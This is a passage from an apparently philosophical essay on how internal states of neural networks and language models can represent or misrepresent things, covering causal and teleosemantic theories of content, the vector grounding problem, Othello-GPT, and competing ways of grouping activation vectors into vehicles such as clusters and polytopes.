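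The outline meets Fodor's conditions better than horses do. If the outline stopped producing *R*, neither horses nor cows would produce it, but the outline would still produce *R* if horses changed shape. So *R* should mean the outline, and since the cow has that outline, responding to it with *R* is not an error. Fodor discussed this difficulty for images on the retina. The difficulty remains even if the network recognises horses from many different outlines. Each outline could then produce *R* without the others, so there would be no single law on which all the rest depended, and by Fodor's conditions *R* would mean nothing.

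Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that electrodes could cause a brain state whether or not anything in the outside world did. This worry applies in practice to artificial neural networks, since researchers often write activations directly into a layer to see the effect.

### The most efficient cause

Robert Rupert's best test theory, from 1999, applies only to simple mental terms for natural kinds, such as horses or gold. On this theory, a term refers to the kind whose members have been most efficient at causing it during the subject's actual life.

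In the encyclopedia's worked example, an animal meets three kinds of thing. A certain state occurs in four of six encounters with the first kind, all three with the second, and one of four with the third. The state means the second kind because it occurs at the highest rate with that kind (100%), although the first kind has caused it more often.

On the farm, horses produce *R* 90% of the time and cows produce it 9% of the time, counting day and night together. *R* therefore means *horse*. "Horse or cow at night" is not a candidate because it is not a natural kind. Under the theory, electrodes also don't affect what *R* means in the many brains they never stimulate.

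Counting only actual encounters creates a different problem. Suppose the camera has photographed 500 horses and only one cow, on the night in question. *R* has then been active for 100% of cows but only 90% of horses, so *R* means *cow* and the network has been misclassifying the horses. A defender could require a minimum number of encounters, but a child who has seen one zebra may well be able to think about zebras.

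Another awkward case in the encyclopedia is the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" A child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing it than on seeing a pig. Language models receive only text, so words are always what prompts their representations of pigs or anything else. The restriction to natural kinds also means that the theory does not cover many of the contents that matter most in AI safety, such as deception.

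### What the state was selected for

Teleosemantics explains content by function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, not by making noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that defenders usually take an item's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it. If a state can have the function of indicating something, it can fail in the same way.

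Suppose that foals have a state that makes them follow whatever causes it, and that foals with this state survived because it kept them with the herd. One night a foal follows a cow. The state's function is to respond to horses, so it has malfunctioned, and the foal has misrepresented the cow as a horse. This would be an error even if no foal had ever met a cow at night before, because following cows would never have helped a foal survive, even though selection would never have acted against it.

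In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier presents Karen Neander's 2017 theory as the view that a simple state has the content *F* if and only if it has the function of being caused by *F*. Other theories replace "being caused by" with "covarying with", which Collier argues can lead to different contents. Millikan puts more weight on what the systems that use the state need in order to do their jobs.

The main objection is that functions are no more definite than correlations. Following horse-shaped things kept foals with the herd as well as following horses did, since nearly everything horse-shaped was a horse. If the function is to respond to horse-shaped things, a foal that follows a horse-shaped cow has made no mistake. Ken Aizawa gives the example of a frog that snaps at flies. We can say that its eye represents flies, because flies are food, or that it represents moving black dots, which are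 worth snapping at because many of them are flies.

Millikan and Neander both reply that the shape did nothing for the animals. Horses protected the foals, and a horse-shaped rock would not have. Nicholas Agar objected to this kind of reply that the best explanation may then involve something more general. The horses mattered because they offered protection, so perhaps the state means *protector*.

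Aizawa's example comes from an online discussion that began when Gualtiero, in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, asked other philosophers whether these attempts to explain content had failed. Frances Egan answered that none of the theories picks out contents as fine-grained as the ones people ordinarily assume, because whatever relation a state has to cows, it also has to undetached parts of cows. Dan Ryder defended teleosemantics by arguing that the most natural causal explanation of why an object-tracking system evolved mentions objects and not their undetached parts. He admitted that this assumes that some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others.

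Ryder's answer works for undetached parts, which nobody would mention in a biological explanation. It is less convincing for frogs, because biologists could sensibly mention either flies or dots. Even so, functions are the best of the five repairs. They explain how a state can be wrong in usual conditions, and even most of the time. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, also counts error and unreliable representation among the theory's advantages over its rivals.

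### Contents without a correlation

Even if correlation is not enough for content, it might still be necessary. Eric Thomson took this position in the same discussion, describing information as the core to which a theory must add other ingredients. But for several kinds of content, correlation does not seem necessary either.

Unicorns are the simplest example. There are no unicorns, so no state can raise the probability of one above 0. But people can think about unicorns.

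One response is that a law can link unicorns to a state even though no unicorns exist, because the law covers what would happen if they did. This does not help with Vulcan, the planet that astronomers once believed orbited between Mercury and the Sun, because laws connect properties, not individuals. Another response is that the thought of a unicorn is built from simpler representations of horses, horns and having, each of which correlates with what it represents. This is more promising, and a similar description might work for Vulcan. Applying this response to a network, though, would require evidence that the unicorn state is built from those parts.

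Mathematical truths have the opposite problem. The probability that 7 is prime is 1 whether or not any particular state occurs, so again no state can raise it. The addition function also can't cause anything. Defenders of causal theories usually concede this and say they are offering sufficient conditions for content, not necessary ones. Logical and mathematical terms may get their meanings from the inferences they take part in. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a paper about whether the internal states of language models refer to anything in the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept this for words such as "and" and "or", but treat them as a small and special group.

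Angela Mendelovici has argued from states that misrepresent in the same way every time. Some philosophers think that nothing is really coloured. If they are right, the experience of red depends reliably on how surfaces reflect light, but there is no redness for it to correlate with. Representing things as intrinsically heavy would be a similar error, because nothing has a weight that stays the same everywhere. A person who represented objects this way would still do so consistently, and would wrongly expect a rock that is heavy on Earth to be hard to lift on the moon.

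Mendelovici's argument requires only that these cases be possible. If content required a correlation with colour, the fact that people represent colours would prove that colours exist, and a theory of content should not settle that question. The experience of red is also harder to break into parts than the thought of a unicorn, so the reply about horses and horns does not work here. Marc Artiga defended teleosemantics against the examples in 2013, and Mendelovici published a refined version of the argument in 2016.

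Most alarm signals meet the correlation condition, even when they are usually false. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, an animal that has to detect predators does well to accept many false alarms, because one missed predator can be fatal. Most of a rabbit's alarms about dogs may therefore be false. Most of the dog detector's responses were also false in the collection where dogs were rare, yet they still made a dog much more likely. Such cases rule out any requirement that a state be usually right, but they are consistent with the weak inequality in the correlation condition.

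The inequality fails if the dogs disappear. Rabbits on an island with no predators may go on freezing at shadows for generations. Their alarms are then always false and no longer correlate with danger. If the alarms still mean danger, as teleosemantics implies, their content must depend on a correlation that held while selection was shaping the state, not on a current one.

So the condition holds in a narrower form. If a state is not built out of other representations and represents a property that things in the world have, it must have been lawfully and positively correlated with that property in the situations that shaped it. This applies to representations of horses, snouts and danger, but not to those of unicorns, prime numbers or, if nothing is coloured, colours.

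The narrower version also means a researcher has to look at what happened in training. If someone sold the horses, the farm camera's *R* could lose its correlation with them and still represent them because of that training.

### Training in place of evolution

Training may play a role in artificial networks similar to the one natural selection plays in organisms. Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this idea for language models, starting from a puzzle that Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up a word and find more Chinese words, but never seems to learn what the words are about. A language model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position with its vectors.

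Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer has two parts, a link that carries information and a history that gives the state a function. The link goes through people, who write about the world they live in, so patterns in their text depend on patterns in the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's states can refer to it in the same way.

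A state's function is harder to establish. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to improve its outputs. Unlike evolution, training involves no population of competing networks, but a state can still persist because it helped. However, a language model first learns to predict the next token of a text, and its success at that depends only on which token comes next. A state selected for predicting words might therefore have the function of tracking only words.

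For this reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call fine-tuning their most straightforward case. Fine-tuning is further training that developers use to make a model more helpful, harmless and accurate. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people rank true answers above false ones, success depends on facts about the world. An internal state that carries information about uranium, and persists because this leads to true answers, has acquired the function of carrying that information. A model with such states can still make things up, but its false answers are then failures of that function, as a false alarm is for the rabbit.

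However, the foal's problem arises here too. People reward answers that they believe are true, and a state that tracked their beliefs would do at least as well in training as one that tracked the facts. If someone labels a dim photograph of a cow "horse", training strengthens the wrong response along with all the right ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply, as Millikan and Neander do, that the facts explain why people ranked the answers as they did. That is plausible for questions whose answers people checked, but for questions they could not check, only their beliefs explain the rankings, and it is much less clear that the model's states have the function of tracking the facts.

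Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in many different ways. A model could memorise the word sequences, but it is usually more efficient to track the situation and predict the words from that, so training should favour states that track the situation.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained to predict Othello moves from lists of moves alone, with no description of the board or the rules. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found directions in its state space that encode whether each square is empty, holds one of the current player's pieces or holds one of the opponent's. When they changed the activations so that an opponent's piece became the player's own, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and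 Millière conclude that these directions have the function of carrying information about the board, and so can misrepresent it.

Othello is an unusually favourable case because its exact rules determine which moves can come next. Most text is not so constrained, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to produce such states only in limited domains. A prompt might also set a temporary standard of success. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, the prompt gave a model several colour names with their numerical codes and asked for the code of another colour. The correct answer depends on the colour. But the weights do not change while a model reads a prompt, so it is debatable whether this counts as selection.

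Giving history this much weight has the strange consequence that two identical networks can differ in what their states represent. If someone filled an untrained network with random weights that all happened to match those of a fully trained model, the two networks would respond identically to every prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the trained network's states would refer to things in the world and the other's would not. Their example adapts Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Landau and Keren report Shea's view that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but would gain some as he learned from his surroundings. A network with fixed weights would not learn in this way, so the accidental copy's states might never gain settled content.

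No coincidence like this will ever happen, but the example shows that, under this theory, an interpretability researcher cannot determine what a network represents from its weights and activations alone. The researcher also needs to know about the network's training, because an identical network could lack the content.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 summary, objected that the theory includes too much. Engineers tune a PID controller, a device that can hold an oven at a set temperature, so that its internal states guide successful behaviour, and the theory might therefore count those states as representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept this, since they deny that having states with content requires a mind or understanding.

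### Error as bad prediction

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a LessWrong dialogue between John and Steve, raises the problem for interpretability researchers. They discuss a network that removes noise from images. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network activates its vector for horses and cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse.

John points out that most interpretability methods look for whatever activates when, and only when, a property is present. A researcher using such a method who saw a vector respond to horses and sometimes to cows might conclude that it was "polysemantic", meaning that it represented several unrelated things. But the vector might represent only horses and sometimes misrepresent a cow as a horse. To tell the difference, John suggests finding out what training optimised the vector for. He offers this as one possible approach,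 without committing to it.

But training rewards a network's outputs, not its individual vectors. Several vectors that each respond to a mixture of animals could together produce the right output every time without any one of them having the function of detecting horses.

Steve also questions whose standard we use when we call an output an error. People say that an image classifier is wrong when it labels a raccoon a cat, but they are the ones who wanted it to find cats. Similarly, a language model that writes that the earth is flat may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, which was predicting the next token.

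One commenter rejected the appeal to functions and proposed that a horse state is mistaken about a cow if and only if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose an observer in the dark expects to see a horse when someone points a flashlight at the animal. The flashlight shows a cow, so the observer was wrong. But if the observer expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, *horse or cow at night* might accurately describe what the state meant. This account does not depend on a history of selection. The commenter added that people can be right or wrong about whether something is a star or a comet, although the difference doesn't particularly matter for their evolutionary fitness.

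This proposal has a real advantage over teleosemantics, because a researcher can test it on the network as it is now. The network that removes noise gives a clear example. If it draws a mane where the original photograph shows horns, the difference is there in the pixels, and nobody has to decide first what the horse vector means. (Harding's experimental test for misrepresentation also looks at how a state affects a model's performance.)

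The commenter's account is incomplete as a theory of content. The observer's expectation of a horse is a representation that can be false, so the account explains one kind of error by relying on another. It can avoid this when the prediction is measurable, such as pixel values or the probability of a token, but then it counts only errors about pixels or tokens. A language model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet with another claim that the earth is flat may have predicted the next words perfectly. By the commenter's standard, it has then made no mistake, even if one of its internal states represents the earth as flat.

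## When two activation patterns count as the same representation

The farm camera's network could mistake a cow for a horse only because the cow's activation vector was in the same set as the horses' vectors. We can't use correlation with horses to determine which vectors belong in that set, because anyone can choose a set that correlates perfectly with whatever they like.

### A perfect correlation by construction

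Collect every activation vector that a photograph of a dog could produce in some layer, and call the collection *D*. Suppose that no other photograph produces any of these vectors, which is plausible in a layer with thousands of units. Then

Pr(dog | *a* ∈ *D*) = 1 and Pr(dog | *a* ∉ *D*) = 0.

The correlation is perfect even though the vectors in *D* may lie anywhere in state space, mixed in with vectors that trucks and mops produce. It also holds beyond any particular sample, because with fixed weights any new photograph of a dog must produce a vector in *D*. The set satisfies even Dretske's demand for certainty.

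This result does not depend on what the network has learned, because an untrained layer with random weights also has a set like *D*, provided different photographs produce different vectors in it. The same layer also has a set of vectors that correlates perfectly with photographs of cats, and another that correlates perfectly with photographs that have an even number of dark pixels.

A layer of three units, each with ten possible activation levels, has 1,000 possible activation vectors, which can be grouped into 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sets. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that each set marks a mathematically definable distinction, but that most are arbitrary divisions of the state space. They count an internal structure as a representation only if it systematically tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible role in the model's computation.

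*D* also makes error impossible, because it contains only vectors that dogs produce. Nobody could use *D* to monitor a network, because they would have to know whether the photograph showed a dog before they could tell whether a new vector belonged to *D*.

### Shea's requirements for a vehicle

Shea's alternative comes out of an argument with sceptics who think that a network merely fits its training examples and that there is nothing more to explain. Shea replies that trained networks often classify new inputs correctly as well, and something must explain how. He therefore asks for a way of sorting activation vectors into vehicles that would

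1. pick out a property of the mechanism by which the network performs its task;
2. leave out the details of individual weights and particular activation patterns;
3. be one that different networks trained on the same task can share;
4. help to explain why the network also gets new inputs right.

A complete list of the weights describes the mechanism perfectly but fails the next two requirements, because networks trained on the same task usually end up with quite different weights. *D* fails the last requirement. Saying that a beagle's vector was in *D* doesn't explain why the network labeled a new photograph of the beagle correctly, because it only repeats that the photograph showed a dog.

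A more common approach treats each unit as a vehicle. Researchers take a unit's content to be what the inputs that activate it have in common, and then read a pattern across the layer as a combination of these contents. Shea calls this the "microfeatural" assumption and thinks it has misled people about networks. The contents it produces are often long disjunctions. A unit that responds to snouts, wheel arches and certain leaves would mean *snout or wheel arch or leaf*. Adding one unit to the layer would change the content of every pattern, because each pattern combines the contents of all the units. Two networks would rarely share any contents, and it is hard to see how such contents could explain success with new inputs.

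These objections still allow a single unit to be a vehicle. In the output layer of a typical classifier, each correct answer activates one unit, and Shea counts these units as vehicles too. He objects to assuming in advance that the intermediate layers work the same way. Sometimes two units in such a layer respond to nearly the same inputs, and he thinks it makes more sense to treat them as parts of one vehicle than to give each its own content.

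### Clusters in state space

Shea proposes finding the vehicles in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) by running the training examples through the trained network again. The researcher records the layer's vector for each example that the network classifies correctly, measures the distance between every pair of vectors, and groups those that are close to each other and far from the rest into clusters, each of which is a vehicle.

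Shea compares this with a digital computer, in which any voltage between 0 and 1.4 volts might count as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1. Engineers can then describe the computation without mentioning exact voltages. He admits the comparison is inexact, because a vector's position within its cluster can affect later layers. Where it does, he would recognise a finer level of vehicles inside the cluster. He also offers a more modest version of the proposal, in which the basic vehicles are the vectors at the cluster centres and every other vector counts as a combination of them.

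One of Shea's examples is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to convert written English into speech sounds. As he describes their analysis, they paired each example with its nearest neighbour in the hidden layer's state space, grouped each pair with the nearest other pair, and continued until they had a tree. The tree divided broadly into vowels and consonants, with some finer divisions into phonetic types. The hidden layer seemed to make a rough classification as a step towards identifying individual sounds.

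The tree's match with phonetics is better evidence of distinct clusters than the tree itself. This procedure makes a tree out of any collection of points, even evenly spread ones, but the branches of an arbitrary scatter would be very unlikely to separate vowels from consonants. Shea cites a similar result from Elman, who in 1990 trained a network to predict the next word of a text. Its inputs were only binary codes for words, but its hidden layer separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones.

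Clusters can help explain success with new inputs because the new vectors often fall into existing clusters. If an unfamiliar spelling produces a vector in the vowel cluster, the later part of the network processes that vector much as it processed those for vowels in training. This would not lead to correct answers so reliably unless the new inputs shared a property with the old ones. Shea takes the cluster's content to be such a property, which must be relevant to the task and distinguish the cluster from others in the layer.

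The network misrepresents a new input if the input's activation vector falls in a cluster but the input lacks that cluster's property. Shea leaves misclassified examples out when he draws the clusters, so his method assumes a standard of correct output. But once he has drawn them, membership depends only on where a vector falls.

### What closeness guarantees

Shea's case for clusters rests on the similar effects that close vectors have on the next layer. If *W* is the matrix of weights between the layers, then two vectors *a* and *a*′ give the next layer inputs that differ by *W*(*a* − *a*′). The size of this difference has a limit:

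|*W*(*a* − *a*′)| ≤ ‖*W*‖ × |*a* − *a*′|,

where ‖*W*‖ is the largest factor by which *W* can stretch any vector. As the distance between *a* and *a*′ shrinks to zero, so does the difference in their effects.

Shea draws a stronger conclusion, that closeness ensures similar treatment whatever the weights are and that nothing else ensures it. Both claims are too strong. In the toy layer, the vectors for the beagle, (0.9, 0.2, 0.7), and the poodle, (0.8, 0.3, 0.6), are only 0.17 apart. But a unit with incoming weights of 20, −20 and 20 would receive 28 from the beagle and 22 from the poodle. If the unit became active only above 25, only the beagle would activate it.

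Vectors that are far apart can also have the same effect. The unit with weights 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3 receives exactly 1.0 from the beagle's vector, and would receive the same from (1.6, 0.2, 0), which is 0.99 away. The poodle's vector is closer to the beagle's but gives the unit only 0.83, so its effect on this unit is less similar.

Training makes such mismatches less likely, at least between categories the network has to tell apart. According to *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), this is because minimising a classifier's usual measure of error implies maximising the mutual information between the categories and the activity just before the decision layer. Efficient learning also expands state space near category boundaries and compresses it elsewhere, which reduces the effect of noise where it would do the most harm.

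Real clusters are less tidy than Shea's diagrams. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, plotted the hidden layers of four small networks that sorted samples into five colours. The vectors were concentrated towards the edges and corners of state space, and Townsend notes that neighbouring clusters may have no substantial gap between them. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* describes something similar in brains, where clusters of neural states for perceptual categories are sometimes connected by regions of gradual transition. Without a gap, a researcher has to choose where one cluster ends, and different grouping methods will give different answers.

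Townsend also objects that a network transforms one vector at a time, so a cluster seems to be the wrong sort of thing to have effects. This objection is easier to answer, because each vector in the cluster can be a vehicle with the same content, and the cluster is just the type to which they all belong. Similarly, a wire in a computer carries one voltage at a time, not the whole range from 0 to 1.4 volts.

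### Regions with exact boundaries

Other proposals divide the space itself instead of grouping the points that occur in it. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions of a space organised by similarity, and proposes that natural concepts correspond to convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. In the toy layer, the set *R* of vectors that extend more than 0.5 along *d* is convex. The vector halfway between the beagle's and the poodle's extends 0.92 along *d*, so it is in *R* too.

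Convexity excludes a scattered set like *D*, but the regions that networks use may not always be convex. *One axis and two features*, a LessWrong post, describes a small network whose 64-dimensional hidden layer encodes eight properties. Seven of them depend only on which side of a plane a vector lies, while the eighth depends on a distance. If the vectors within a certain distance of some point or plane have the eighth property, they form a convex region, but the vectors without it do not. Under a strict convexity rule, the layer could then represent the property but not its absence.

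The network's own weights can supply the boundaries. Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, identifies vehicles with polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Townsend explains the idea with a network whose hidden layer has two units, with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and whose single output unit computes

*y* = tanh(2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + 0.3).

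The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. A positive output assigns the input to one class and a negative output to the other. The line 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + 0.3 = 0 therefore divides the state space into two polytopes.

Polytopes can group vectors very differently than clusters do. The vectors (0, −0.09) and (0, −0.11) are only 0.02 apart, but they are in different polytopes because their sums, 0.03 and −0.03, have opposite signs. The vector (1, 1) is in the same polytope as (0, −0.09), although the two are about 1.5 apart.

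Azhar finds the content of a polytope by comparing how much each class of input contributes to its mutual information with the inputs. In an example that Townsend reports, a network sorts ten inputs, one of which falls on the wrong side of the line. Suppose there are five inputs in each class. One polytope then contains all five inputs from its own class and the stray one from the other. The two contributions are

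0.5 × log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.6)] = 0.37 bits

for its own class and

0.1 × log₂ [0.1 / (0.5 × 0.6)] = −0.16 bits

for the other. The polytope means the first class, so the network has misrepresented the stray input.

Azhar's boundaries are exact, and a researcher can calculate them from the weights without choosing a grouping method. But polytopes drawn from the final output tend to match the output's classes. If a network like NETtalk had one output for each sound, each sound would have its own polytope, and the broader division between vowels and consonants would not appear as a vehicle.

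A finer version uses the units of later layers. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit in the next layer divides the state space into a side where it is active and a side where it outputs zero. Together, several units divide the space into regions called polytopes, and the same units are active throughout each region. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes describing networks in terms of these regions instead of neurons or directions.

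A hundred units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and silent, each corresponding to a different polytope. Two photographs of dogs will usually land in different polytopes, so even though the boundaries are exact, researchers still have to decide which polytopes are alike and what they have in common. Commenters on the Alignment Forum version of *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens* discuss this problem for pictures of sunny days. One suggestion is that such pictures share some subset of units in the same state. A co-author calls the issue a major research question and says the team used clustering to capture how small regions of activation mean one thing.

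### Similar in what respect?

In a 1972 essay, later published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that appeals to similarity usually explain nothing. Any two things are alike in some way but never in every way, so calling them similar is either trivial or false until someone names a respect in which they are similar.

Counting shared properties does not help if belonging to any class of things, however arbitrary, counts as a property. Any two of *n* things then share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. If the only things are the vectors for the beagle, the poodle and the truck, the beagle's and the poodle's vectors share two properties: belonging to that pair and belonging to the whole trio. The beagle's and the truck's also share two. This is the problem with *D* in another form, because allowing arbitrary sets makes every pair of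 vectors equally similar.

If we count only the important properties, similarity depends on who is comparing, because different people find different properties important. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a passer-by may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about where they are going. Even someone who knows which respects matter may be unable to combine them. *Trouble with overall similarity* argues that a useful measure of overall similarity must let greater similarity in one respect make up for less in another, and that no such trade-off exists. The usual distance in state space simply gives every unit the same weight.

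Goodman also shows that similarity between pairs does not determine what a whole group has in common. He imagines three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Every pair shares a colour, but no colour is on all three. Activation vectors can have the same structure:

(1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1).

The first two vectors share the second unit, the last two share the third, and the remaining pair shares the first. No unit is active in all three. Every pair of vectors is √2 apart, so the distances do not reveal any subgroups.

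The next layer may still treat them as a group. A rectified unit with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5 responds equally to all three vectors because their total activation is the same, but it stays inactive when only one input unit is fully active. A unit with weights of 1, 0 and 0 would respond to (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) but not to (0, 1, 1). Whether the three vectors are one vehicle therefore depends on which of these units the network has.

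Goodman adds that once we name the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes unnecessary. Two things that are similar in being red are just two red things. This is compatible with the similarity condition, which already requires the members of *R* to be alike in a respect that matters to the network's operation. But whether patterns meet the condition then depends entirely on that respect, and closeness in state space is only one candidate for it.

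### Changing the distances without changing the behaviour

Distance alone is a poor criterion for whether two activation patterns count as the same representation. Multiplying a rectified unit's input by a positive number *c* multiplies its output by *c*. A programmer can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights (and any constant added to its input) by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The unit's activations become ten times as large, but the next layer receives the same input as before, so the network's output doesn't change for any input.

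Take a layer of two such units and scale up the second one:

| Photograph | Original vector | Vector after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | (3, 1) | (3, 10) |
| Dog outdoors | (3, 2) | (3, 20) |
| Truck indoors | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Truck outdoors | (1, 2) | (1, 20) |

Before scaling, the indoor dog is 1 away from the outdoor dog and 2 away from the indoor truck, so the dogs form one cluster and the trucks another. After scaling, the two dogs are 10 apart, while the indoor dog is still 2 away from the indoor truck. The clusters are now *indoors* and *outdoors*, even though the network still computes the same thing.

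Shea accepts that the scale of a state space is arbitrary and says that his method needs only relative distances. Scaling every unit by the same amount preserves relative distances, but scaling only one unit changes them. Shea also discusses Smolensky's point that in a linear network, one can replace distributed patterns with single active units without changing what the network does. He sets this aside because almost all interesting networks are non-linear. But networks of rectified units are non-linear too, and one can still scale a single unit in them without changing what the network does.

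Training may favour a particular scale. Developers often penalise large weights, and among networks that behave the same way, the usual penalty is smallest when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equal in overall size. In practice this may keep the distances from being badly misleading. But the clusters then depend partly on which penalty the developers chose, and it would be odd if that choice determined whether a network represents dogs or the outdoors.

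A better repair is to compare vectors by their effects. Let *g* be everything the network does after the layer in question. The distance between two vectors is then |*g*(*a*) − *g*(*a*′)| instead of |*a* − *a*′|. Suppose *g* is a single output unit that computes a weighted sum, with weights of 2 and 0.1. Its outputs are 6.1 and 6.2 for the two dogs, and 2.1 and 2.2 for the two trucks. After the scaling, the weights are 2 and 0.01 and the four outputs are the same, so dogs still group with dogs.

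This only works if *g* runs all the way to the output. If *g* stops at a later hidden layer, rescaling the units there can change the distances again. But useful differences may disappear at the output. A network might recognise one dog by its snout and another by its collar, and answer "dog" with equal confidence for both. The two hidden states would count as the same vehicle if we compared only those answers, even though one carries information about snouts and the other about collars.

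Language models raise a further problem because the effect of an activation vector depends on the rest of the text. Two vectors might lead to the same next word in a recipe but different ones in a legal contract. A researcher therefore has to decide which texts to include in the comparison, which is the reference-class problem again, applied to vehicles instead of correlations. Measuring effects removes the dependence on arbitrary scales, but researchers still have to specify the effects and circumstances before they can group the vectors.

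### Finding the same pattern twice in a brain

Neuroscientists face these choices with much less information about the system. Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* addresses philosophers who doubt that there are objective facts about contents but think that vehicles are real. Their best evidence is that researchers find the same pattern of activity again with other instruments, at other times and in other brains. Such a pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. But researchers need a way to tell when two patterns are the same before they can use this evidence.

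Some experimenters genetically modify animals so that active neurons produce a green fluorescent protein. Suppose a similar group of neurons glows in two animals performing the same task. The vehicle might be the arrangement of the glowing neurons, the connections among them, or their connections to other areas. Requiring all the connections to match would be far too strict, because connections differ greatly between brains and change from moment to moment within one brain.

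The question is no easier for single neurons. A neuron fires a sequence of electrical pulses, or spikes, and the vehicle could be each spike, the whole sequence or the average rate. Researchers must then decide how closely two spikes have to coincide if timing matters, or how far the rate may vary if the rate matters. Mace finds that they usually settle such questions by convention, stipulation or the resolution of their instruments.

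In practice, neuroscientists deal with the problem by coarse-graining, or deliberately discarding detail. They smooth sequences of spikes, average over many electrodes or look for an active patch in roughly the same region. They also consider function, counting similar patterns in similar places as the same vehicle if they respond to the same stimulus and help produce the same behaviour. Mace adapts Shea's four requirements to describe this practice. A good grouping should play a role in the task, ignore incidental detail, be recognisable in other brains and help explain performance.

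Mace thinks coarse-graining justifies what neuroscientists do, but not the belief that the resulting vehicles are real. Averaging might lump together patterns that the brain keeps separate, or remove the details that make a pattern a representation. An experimenter might create a pattern that does not occur naturally, and activating it could still change behaviour and teach us something about the brain.

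Better instruments will help only if we can check that they detect real vehicles, and the obvious check is whether other methods find the same ones. Mace similarly argues that a vehicle need not be real just because manipulating it has effects, since current interventions on the brain are too imprecise to show exactly which property of the activity caused those effects.

This last reply is much weaker for artificial networks, because a researcher can record every activation and change one number while leaving the others alone. The researcher still has to decide which similarities matter, though, since even perfect records do not determine whether to group vectors by unit, cluster or polytope.

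### The network's own groupings

A realist's best reply is that the system, not the researcher, groups the activation patterns. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends a similar view about contents. Frances Egan argues that scientists choose contents for convenience, for example when they say that a brain area represents faces although *two dots above a curved line* would fit the data equally well. Heemskerk responds with Chang and Tsao's study of face recognition, and argues that what the system can discriminate and decode limits the contents researchers may assign.

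Heemskerk adds that a difference in the system itself must affect either what the system does in exercising some ability or how it does it. A realist about vehicles can use this test to say that two activation vectors are the same vehicle, relative to an ability, if replacing one with the other changes neither the performance nor the way the network achieves it. The snout and collar states then count as different vehicles even when both lead to the answer "dog", because the network reaches that answer in different ways. *Situated Neural Representations* offers a related form of realism, in which an internal state has the causal power to track its target and to guide behaviour towards it.

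In an artificial network, a researcher can make the replacement directly by copying a layer's activation vector from one photograph into the processing of another. The results can also count against a proposed grouping. If a cluster drawn around the vectors for a thousand dogs also contains vectors from new photographs that have quite different effects, the cluster was not a vehicle for that ability. *D* cannot fail this way because it implies nothing about its members' effects.

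Mace could object that the researcher still picks the ability. But that choice only determines which question the researcher asks, not the answer. Whether two vectors make NETtalk produce the same sound is a fact about NETtalk, just as whether two suitcases weigh the same is a fact about the suitcases, even if only the pilot needs to know.

The harder problem for the realist is how much difference to tolerate. If the effects must be identical, the beagle's and the poodle's vectors are different vehicles, because they give the next unit sums of 1.0 and 0.83. If small differences are acceptable, matching vectors may not form consistent groups, as Goodman described. Suppose sums within 0.2 of each other count as the same. A vector that gives 1.0 then matches one that gives 0.85, which matches one that gives 0.7, but the first and last do not match.

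Some networks contain a processing step that gives the similarity class a boundary no researcher chose. For example, a rectified unit that becomes active only above 0.5 outputs zero for every vector below that threshold, and a program that outputs only its most probable label gives the same output for a beagle and a poodle. Where effects vary smoothly, as they do for the rectified unit above 0.5, some pairs of vectors are clearly more alike than others, but there may be no fact about exactly where one vehicle ends and the next begins.

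## Comparing relations between patterns instead of the patterns themselves

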